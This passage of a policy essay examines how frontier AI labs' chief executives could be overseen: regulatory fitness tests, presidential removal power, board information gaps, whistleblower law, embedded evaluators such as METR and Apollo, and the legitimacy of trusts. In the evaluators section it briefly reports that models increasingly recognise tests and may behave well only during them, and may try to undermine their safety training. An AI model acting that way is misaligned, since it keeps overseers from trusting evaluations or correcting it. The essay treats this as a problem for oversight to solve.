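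Each senior manager also has a written statement of responsibilities. When the firm breaks a rule in an area a manager was responsible for, regulators can penalise him if they show that he failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in his position. They can fine him, withdraw his approval or ban him from the industry. He can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, which hears the evidence afresh.

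Regulators used the regime twice against Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays. In 2018 they fined him £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but he kept his job. He left in November 2021, after he and the bank learned the preliminary conclusions of an investigation into how he had described his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority decided to ban him and fine him £1.8 million. The tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025 but cut the fine to £1.1 million.

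The formal process that was supposed to remove Staley thus ended more than three and a half years after he left. The preliminary findings had already persuaded him and the board that he should go. OpenAI's directors had no comparable findings to show employees in 2023. Employees might have found a regulator's investigator more believable than the directors, provided they thought the investigator was fair, because the investigator would have had no rivalry with Altman and no seat on the board.

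Penalties against individuals under the regime have been rare. Requiring approval in advance could also make it harder to replace a chief executive quickly, because regulators would have to approve an emergency successor too. The British rules have long allowed a temporary replacement to serve for up to 12 weeks without approval. Without a similar exemption, dismissing a lab's chief executive could leave the lab with nobody legally able to run it.

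### Elon Musk and the Tesla chairmanship

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, can ask a court to bar someone from serving as an officer or director of any public company. The person must have broken certain anti-fraud rules in a way that shows they are unfit for such a post, a standard Congress lowered from "substantial unfitness" in 2002. Judges usually consider how serious the conduct was, whether the person had done it before, and how likely it is to recur.

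The SEC uses the power often. It obtained bars against 133 people in the 2023 financial year and 124 in 2024, and most of the people barred did not run famous companies.

On 7 August 2018, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him for fraud on 27 September and asked the court to bar him from serving as an officer or director of a public company. Tesla's shares fell by about 14% the next day. On 29 September, Musk agreed to step down as Tesla's chairman for at least three years, and he and the company agreed to pay $20 million each. Tesla also had to add two independent directors and supervise his public statements. Musk admitted no wrongdoing and remained chief executive.

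The SEC got its result in less than eight weeks because the main evidence was a public message. Secret safety tests would take much longer to investigate. The SEC also settled for far less than it first sought. Jay Clayton, its chairman, said at the time that the skills and support of particular individuals could be important to a company's success, and that the SEC had to consider shareholders' interests. The New York Times reported that Musk had threatened to resign if Tesla's board made him settle before the lawsuit. Investors and a star executive therefore had some power over the outcome of a federal agency's case.

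The settlement also shows that taking away a founder's title can have little effect. Musk lost the chairmanship but kept his shares, his job and his influence over the directors. An AI regulator that wanted to restrain a founder would therefore have to specify what he could no longer do.

### Applying these tests to a lab

No bill in Congress seems to propose a fitness test for the heads of frontier labs. The best-known licensing proposals have concerned models and companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to take the licence away. Later that year, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that an independent body should license developers. An early version of California's SB 1047 would have required a senior officer to certify a lab's compliance under penalty of perjury, though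 it would not have tested the officer's fitness for the job. Legislators later dropped the perjury clause.

The 2023 accusations against Altman show how the banking test might apply to an AI executive. Ilya Sutskever alleged in a memo that Altman had shown a consistent pattern of lying. If an agency had proved that Altman misled the directors on important matters, it could probably have established a breach of duty and personal dishonesty. The effect would have been harder to prove. The agency would have had to show probable damage to OpenAI, which was flourishing, or a benefit to Altman, who held no shares in it directly. Under the British test, it could have withheld approval simply because it was not satisfied of his integrity.

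The regulator's power would therefore depend heavily on the wording of an AI law. Congress would have to replace the test of harm to depositors in banking law with something like a serious risk to the public, and decide how likely that harm must be. Under a strict test, the regulator couldn't act until an accident happened, while a loose test would let it remove almost anyone, since reasonable experts already think that every frontier lab is taking serious risks.

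Dishonesty is also the easier half of the problem. A chief executive could be fully honest with his board, the public and the government and still release models too quickly because he believed a rival would do more harm. To remove him, a regulator would have to prove continuing disregard for safety, which means first establishing what safety required. The SAFE draft's binding standards would give the regulator a basis for judging him, but the revised FRONTIER Act would not. Rules about models therefore probably have to come before a power over executives, or at least alongside it.

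### Fewer places for staff and money to go

Bank regulators can bar a person from the whole banking industry. A similar ban in AI would have prevented Sam Altman from taking the job Microsoft offered him in 2023 after OpenAI's board fired him, as long as the law covered Microsoft's AI research. The strongest practical argument for giving this power to a regulator is that a board or trust can't stop other companies from hiring an executive it has removed.

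The law would have to define the industry carefully. If it covered only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as the main duties in SB 53 do, a barred chief executive could found a new lab that had billions in investment but no sales. A better definition would also include companies that spend heavily on computing power. The ban would also have to cover advisers with real authority, or a barred executive could run a lab without holding office in it.

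Staff might accept a rule that applies to every company more readily than a decision by their own board. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The signatories included chief executives and founders. An employee can sign such a statement and still oppose their own company slowing down alone. The statement is weaker evidence that employees would accept the removal of a chief executive they admire.

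Investors would have fewer alternatives too. Moving their money from one American lab to another would not avoid a rule that bound both, though they could invest abroad or try to change the rule. Hashim and colleagues report that AI companies and campaigners are likely to spend far more on the 2028 election than they did on the 2026 midterms. A national regulator would shift some of the pressure from company boards to Congress, where it would at least take longer to have an effect than it did at OpenAI.

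### Speed, skill and industry influence

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a rule requiring tests before release depends on the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation having the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. If the center fell behind, it would have to delay safe models or approve dangerous ones without examining them properly. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

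Regulators may need less technical skill to judge executives than to judge models. Courts and tribunals regularly use emails and witnesses to decide whether executives have lied or ignored warnings. An agency that could not build a good test of whether a model has dangerous biology skills might still prove that a chief executive had concealed the results of such a test. But if the dispute was over whether the test was any good, the agency would still need the technical skill it lacked.

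Toner and McCauley also warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies and protect the leading ones from competition, and that policymakers had to act independently of the large labs. They applied this warning to Altman's own calls for regulation. If a licence cost $50 million a year in staff, tests and legal advice, Anthropic would earn that in little more than half a day, while a start-up might have to abandon its plans. Exempting small developers reduces this problem, but it gives companies just below the threshold a reason to stay there.

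Labs can also weaken the rules before any regulator exists. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. Hashim favours strong regulation, so Anthropic might well describe its draft differently. Still, if a company with an independent trust and a reputation for caution proposes weak rules for itself, Congress should probably not expect other AI companies to propose stronger ones.

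Legislators who want the companies' expertise have to talk to them. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, says he has spent four years learning from experts, companies and researchers, and welcomes the largest labs' calls for regulation. He also wants independent monitors at every company, including those that don't volunteer. This contact becomes dangerous when officials hear only from the companies, or expect to work for the labs later. Paying regulators well and making them wait before they join a lab would help, though the wait would also shrink the small pool of qualified people.

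### A regulator whom the president can dismiss

For 90 years, Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from politics by letting the president dismiss them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In March 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without claiming any such cause, and she sued.

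On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three. The majority held that the FTC commissioners' protection from removal without cause was unconstitutional, and explicitly overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). It based its reasoning on the Constitution's grant of executive power to the president (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*). Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). An agency that licensed AI models or barred executives would look much more like the FTC.

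Congress therefore probably cannot create a federal AI regulator whose head is safe from dismissal by the president. The three December proposals place the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can already dismiss at will. The SAFE draft would give the present secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his successors legal power to block releases like the one he reportedly warned Altman against in June.

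If the president can dismiss the regulator's head, a personal fitness test would be more dangerous than a power to block models. When Trump demanded in 2025 that Intel's chief executive resign, Trump had no legal means of forcing him out. If a regulator had been applying such a test, Trump could have told it to open a case and dismissed its head for refusing. Chief executives would therefore have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the White House, even if the regulator never acted against anyone.

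The SEC must prove its case to a federal judge, whom the president cannot dismiss, before it can bar a company director in an ordinary fraud case. An AI law could include a similar safeguard. It could let a regulator suspend a chief executive for perhaps two weeks in an emergency, then require the regulator to persuade a judge that the suspension should continue. Going to court would be slower than an official's order, but a judge can hear an urgent case within days. The judge would also have to give reasons, which staff and investors could read before deciding what to do.

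Courts offer much less protection against a president who wants to shield a chief executive. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision to take no enforcement action. If the White House told the federal regulator to leave a favoured lab alone, a member of the public could rarely compel the regulator to act. A state regulator could still act, because the president cannot dismiss officials in California or New York. Governors and local employers can put pressure on those officials, but a chief executive would find it harder to win the favour of every state regulator at once than to win the president's.

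## How an outside body learns what insiders know

Trustees, attorneys general and regulators can resist a lab's staff and investors better than an ordinary board can, but they know less about what happens inside the company. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on having the relevant information.

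In the model from Aghion and Tirole's "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations", a board must choose among several projects, some of them disastrous. The board has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the executive has probability *e*. An informed board picks the project it likes best. An uninformed board does better by accepting the executive's proposal than by picking blindly, as long as their interests are not too far apart. The executive therefore makes the decision with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If he always knows the facts and the board knows them one time in five, he makes 80% of the decisions, although the board could legally overrule every one.

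The model also shows when a board has reason to find out more. Suppose the best project is worth *B* to the board, and the executive's favourite is worth a fraction *a* of that on average. Before counting the cost of research, the board can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB*. Going from knowing nothing to knowing everything is therefore worth (1 − *ea*)*B* to the board. If the executive is fully informed, that is 10% of *B* when *a* is 0.9, but 70% when *a* is 0.3. Directors who trust their chief executive therefore have little reason to check, and if they never do, they may not discover that their trust is misplaced.

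### What OpenAI's directors were not told

Unlike Aghion and Tirole's board, OpenAI's directors sometimes did not know that there was a decision to make. Helen Toner testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, which is a reason for caution, but her evidence agrees with Toner's.

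Tasha McCauley told the court, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). After Altman's dismissal, she and other directors heard reports that he and Greg Brockman were telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The two men had worked with those employees for years, but the outside directors knew far fewer of them and so probably had little idea how they would react to the decision.

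Even senior insiders could receive wrong information. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had incorrectly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*). In Keach Hagey's account, Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that impression. A colleague who works at the company can make such a check quickly, but a director who visits a few times a year would probably not know that one was needed.

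Altman disputes that he was dishonest. He testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board", spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had handled his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Under cross-examination he acknowledged having heard people call him deceptive (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). In 2024 he said that OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, built on a model that had been available for months, and that he had talked to the board about release plans. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's shift towards profit, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors.

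Altman says he had talked to the directors about release plans but expected ChatGPT to be a low-key preview. It turned out to be the most important launch in the company's history. If his account is right, the board had an information problem even without any dishonesty. Any overseer that relies on a chief executive to judge which plans matter will be misinformed when he misjudges them, as well as when he lies.

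### How much information is worth: an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one chief executive in five is unfit to run a lab. A board close to the staff detects 90% of the unfit ones and wrongly accuses 10% of the fit ones, but staff and investors reverse most of its dismissals, so only 20% last. An outside body knows less, so it detects only 60% of the unfit ones and wrongly accuses 20% of the fit ones, but 90% of its dismissals last.

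For the board, lasting correct removals come to 20% × 90% × 20% = 3.6% of all chief executives, and lasting wrongful removals come to 80% × 10% × 20% = 1.6%. The table shows the same calculations for the outside body, with its original information and with better information.

| | Board close to staff | Outside body | Outside body, better informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit chief executives detected | 90% | 60% | 80% |
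| Fit chief executives wrongly accused | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Dismissals that last | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Lasting correct removals, as a share of all chief executives | 3.6% | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Lasting wrongful removals, as a share of all chief executives | 1.6% | 14.4% | 7.2% |

Replacing the board with the poorly informed outside body adds 7.2 percentage points of correct removals and 12.8 points of wrongful ones. The change is worthwhile only if leaving an unfit chief executive in place does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as removing a fit one (12.8 ÷ 7.2). Anyone who thinks a reckless head of a frontier lab could cause a catastrophe will easily accept that ratio. But only 43% of this body's lasting removals would be correct, so staff who noticed would have good reason to distrust it.

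Better information changes the result a good deal. If the outside body detects 80% of unfit chief executives and wrongly accuses 10% of fit ones, the threshold falls to about 0.5. The outside body would then be preferable to the board even if wrongly removing a fit chief executive did nearly twice as much harm as leaving an unfit one in charge.

The result depends on how common unfit chief executives are. If they were one in ten instead of one in five, the original threshold of 1.8 would rise to 4, because there would be more fit people to accuse by mistake. The example also ignores the damage from failed dismissals. Counting it would favour the outside body, which would try and fail to remove only 2.8% of all chief executives. The board would try to remove 26% and fail with 20.8%. However, the example assumes that correct and wrongful dismissals are equally likely to last. If staff can often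 tell which are wrongful, they will mostly reverse those, and the board will do better than in the table.

### Notice and meetings

Anthropic's trustees have had advance notice of certain important actions, but such notice helps only with the kinds of decisions listed beforehand. A rule requiring notice of "major" releases might not have covered ChatGPT, since OpenAI apparently did not expect it to be one. A lab could avoid this problem by using triggers that don't depend on management's judgment, such as any training run above a stated size or any new model offered to more than 10,000 people.

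Regular meetings let an overseer ask about things that are not on a list. California's attorney general can already meet OpenAI's senior managers every quarter, but managers choose what to volunteer, and their chief executive will usually learn what they said. The New York Stock Exchange requires a listed company's audit committee to meet internal and outside auditors separately from management. A lab could similarly have the person who runs its safety tests meet the trustees alone every month, so that the meeting itself would not suggest that anything was wrong. The trustees could also have a veto over that person's dismissal, since someone who fears being fired might be careful about what they say.

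### Whistleblowers

In June 2024, current and former staff published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about dangers at AI companies. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and they said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer complained that they gave few details, but those agreements would have left them little room to give more. The letter followed a row over OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms.

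California's SB 53 now protects lab employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. At Anthropic, a report accusing Dario Amodei would therefore be withheld from him but shared with the other officers and directors, including his sister and the Trust's directors.

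The act would probably not have covered the accusations in Ilya Sutskever's 2023 memo, which were serious but did not obviously concern a catastrophic risk. The act also protects employees only if they report to certain recipients, mainly the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to fix the problem. Anthropic's trustees are not employees and have no authority over daily management, so someone who took a concern directly to them might well be unprotected. The legislature could fix this by adding people charged with guarding a company's mission to the list.

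Anthropic's stock market listing also brought its employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people at listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Lying to investors about a model's safety may be fraud, though an unsafe model is not fraud in itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. SB 53 offers no such reward. Even if it did, 30% of its maximum penalty for a single violation would be $300,000, probably much less than the value of the unvested shares many lab researchers would risk losing.

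### Staff surveys

Answering an anonymous survey takes far less courage than filing a formal report, and the results can show whether a problem is widespread. In 2016, while Boeing was seeking certification for its 737 MAX, it surveyed employees who carried out safety approvals on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the House transportation committee's investigation of the aircraft's two later crashes, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey found the problem years before the crashes, but no outsider had both the results and the power to act on them.

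Trustees could write the questions for a similar survey at a lab, hire a polling firm to run it and receive the answers directly. They should ask about events, such as whether a manager has asked the employee to leave a result out of a safety report. Asking whether staff approve of the chief executive would mostly measure his popularity, as OpenAI's letter of November 2023 did. But surveys are poor at finding secrets. If Murati was the only person to whom Altman misdescribed the lawyers' advice, hers would have been one unhappy answer among hundreds.

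### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs have long invited outsiders to test finished models shortly before release. Evaluators now want to watch training as well, because models have become better at recognising tests and may behave well only during them. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, wants to compare saved versions of a model from different stages of training to find when a worrying behaviour began. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research wants to check whether a model has ever tried to undermine its own safety training, since the public currently has only the companies' word on this. Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, relays both men's remarks from TechCrunch. Evaluators also want clear terms, ideally backed by law, that establish whether they are watchdogs or contractors.

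The terms of outside access have improved during 2026, mostly for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the older kind of arrangement. The reviewers read Anthropic's internal report and little else, and Anthropic could redact their review or stop its publication, though it did neither. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the final publication. But any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information.

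In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Within days, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such arrangements (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff received equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

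METR's first results show what this access can reveal. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was not a lie, but a trustee who read only that version would have been more confident that the figure was below two than the people who wrote it were. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

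The public still has to take much of this on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a fair commercial concern and possibly a safety concern. That concern does not apply to the Trust, whose members can keep the evidence confidential. Anthropic could give the trustees METR's full findings at almost no risk, and METR could brief them without management in the room.

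METR's assessment was also small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is little more than half a year's work for one person, which was enough to study one subject closely but not to learn how a chief executive treats his board.

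OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

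### Who pays the evaluators

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, apart from free use of the company's models. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture involves far more money. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluators. Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it could lose a good deal of business if it wrote a harsh report.

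*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. Smokestack readings are easier to repeat than judgments about why a model behaves as it does, but labs could copy the central fund and the random assignment fairly easily.

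The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the labs. They would not depend on a lab's money or goodwill and, most importantly, the lab could not remove them after an unwelcome report. Present evaluators work at the labs' invitation, and METR wrote in its pilot report that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgment calls, including how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

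### What nuclear and bank inspectors have missed

The closest precedent for employee-like access is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice, since the late 1970s, of stationing resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The commission's rules require the operator to give them an office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The operator may not warn workers that an inspector is on the way.

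Even so, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio missed one of the industry's most serious safety failures. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in 2004 that inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully reported them. The commission's inspector general had already found that officials let the plant keep running into February partly to spare its owner the cost of an earlier shutdown. The inspectors seem to have failed mainly because they lacked expertise, while their superiors were too considerate of the company.

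Large banks have also had resident examiners for decades. About 65 of them worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion on a portfolio the examiners had barely noticed. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the portfolio out of some of its regular reports to the examiners, and working on site did not help them much without that information.

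The evidence that inspectors grow close to the firms they inspect is mostly testimony. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. His 2009 report described excessive deference to the banks, and one supervisor told him that new colleagues showed signs of capture within weeks. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded colleagues discussing how gently to treat the bank. She said the New York Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit.

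Inspectors can also see a problem and fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review criticised supervisors for being slow to force the bank to fix them.

Resident inspectors at labs are probably still worth having, even if they miss things, because managers behave differently when watched. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a regional regulator of savings banks that moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 and lost most of its supervisory staff, who chose not to go. The savings banks it oversaw took more risks while supervision was thin, and more of them later failed.

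The nuclear commission limits inspectors to about seven years at one site so that they do not become too attached to it. Seven years would be much too long at a frontier lab, but frequent rotation is difficult in such a small field. Before joining OpenAI, Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which is now assessing OpenAI. METR grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Such ties make it hard to find an inspector who has no former colleagues at the lab and does not hope to work there. They do not show that anyone has been lenient with a friend, and they may help outsiders understand what they see.

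### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Balesni was one of three safety researchers whose dismissal from OpenAI became public on 1 October 2026, along with Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also taken part in that investigation. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe.

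OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also told Fortune of a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals to METR.

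The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety overseers, including the Safety and Security Committee. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its rules for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says senior people supported this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

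Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. She says the company gave her access for recruiting and that she asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to act. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny giving The Information the material for an article about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor.

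Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have shared more than a written policy allowed while sincerely believing that their managers approved. Outsiders cannot judge without seeing the policies and the messages, which OpenAI has not published. The company may have good reasons for withholding them, including the privacy of the people it dismissed. But the Safety and Security Committee could ask for these records. It would be a natural body to review the case because it relies on staff for warnings and so has a direct interest in how the company treats them.

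OpenAI had already faced a similar dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024. He said that he had angered managers by sending directors a memo about weak security, and that the company's stated reason for dismissing him was that he had shared a document with outside researchers. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him for raising concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* goes through Aschenbrenner's account.

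The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, so the worst of that fear has not come true. The researchers also worried that colleagues would become afraid to speak. That is harder to check, and it does not depend on who is right about the policies. An employee who is unsure what Korbak did wrong will be careful with the next evaluator. SB 53 would probably be little comfort, because it does not protect disclosures to METR, which is a private organisation.

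### Whether staff would talk to someone who can remove their leader

Employees have more reason to speak to a body that can act on what they say. Sutskever's behaviour in 2023 supports this. He said in an October 2025 deposition that he had waited to act until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He then sent the independent directors a memo that would disappear after they read it, because he feared a leak. He presumably would not have taken that risk for directors who could only advise.

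An outside body's power to remove a chief executive can also discourage employees from speaking to it. An employee who mentions a worrying meeting to a METR researcher expects, at most, a paragraph in a report. If the same remark could start the removal of a founder, the employee might worry about the share price, the colleagues who admire him and the chance of having misunderstood. Executives who know that trustees will read their messages may also write fewer of them down. In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer control by the principal similarly gives the agent less reason to gather information.

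In the 1970s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 they have instead reported to NASA, which has no power over them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Lab employees, by contrast, would mostly be reporting somebody else's conduct, and they fear the chief executive more than the regulator, but a neutral recipient would help with that fear too.

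A lab's trustees could appoint someone to hear employees' concerns in confidence, perhaps a retired judge with a small technical staff. The judge would tell the trustees only when several people had described the same problem or when documents supported one person's account. This would filter out grudges and protect the employees. It would also be slow, and a chief executive could often guess who had talked if only three people had been at the meeting they described.

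Confidentiality also makes it harder for trustees to act, because publishing their evidence might expose the people who supplied it, as OpenAI's directors may have feared in 2023. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI offers a partial solution by allowing Apollo to publish what an employee told it if it can establish the same fact independently. Trustees could likewise use a confidential report to find emails, test records and meeting notes that they are entitled to see. They could then publish a case against the chief executive without relying on any employee's word.

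## Why anyone should accept the decisions of unelected overseers

An overseer with good information and firm legal powers still needs people to accept its decisions. Whether they should is a question of legitimacy. In one sense, a body is legitimate if it has a right to decide, so that people ought to accept its decisions even when they dislike them. Sociologists more often call a body legitimate if people do accept its decisions, whether or not they should.

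In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Sam Altman, but they could not get the staff to comply with their decision. By contrast, in June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 after a reported warning from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, although no law clearly gave him a veto.

### Where a right to decide could come from

An overseer might claim a right to decide because the company's owners agreed to it, because voters chose it, or because a law gave it the task. It might also point to its members' expertise, its fair procedures or its good results. The table shows how these six grounds apply to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the OpenAI Foundation, a government with a golden share, and the kind of federal regulator that bills in Congress would create.

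| Ground | Private trust | Nonprofit board | Government shareholder | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of owners | Strong | Strong | Depends on how freely the company agreed | Not needed |
| Election | None | None | Indirect | Indirect |
| Legal mandate | Weak: a private agreement | Partial: charity law | Partial: a charter clause, sometimes with a statute behind it | Strong, within the statute |
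| Expertise | Partial | Partial | Weak | Depends on hiring |
| Fair procedure | Weak | Weak | Weak, unless the charter requires reasons | Strong: notice, hearing and appeal |
| Good results | Unknown | Mixed | Unknown at AI companies | Mixed in other industries |

The Trust's best claim to authority is that Anthropic's owners consented to it. Investors bought the company's Class A shares even though the company warned them in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", as Lichtenberg reports. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), also accepted shares with almost no votes. People who come to own Anthropic through an index fund will have consented only weakly, since the fund buys whatever is in the index. Owners can agree to earn less, so their consent answers an investor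 who complains that the trustees cost him money. But it doesn't answer a member of the public who thinks the trustees were too lax, because owners can't agree to a risk on behalf of strangers.

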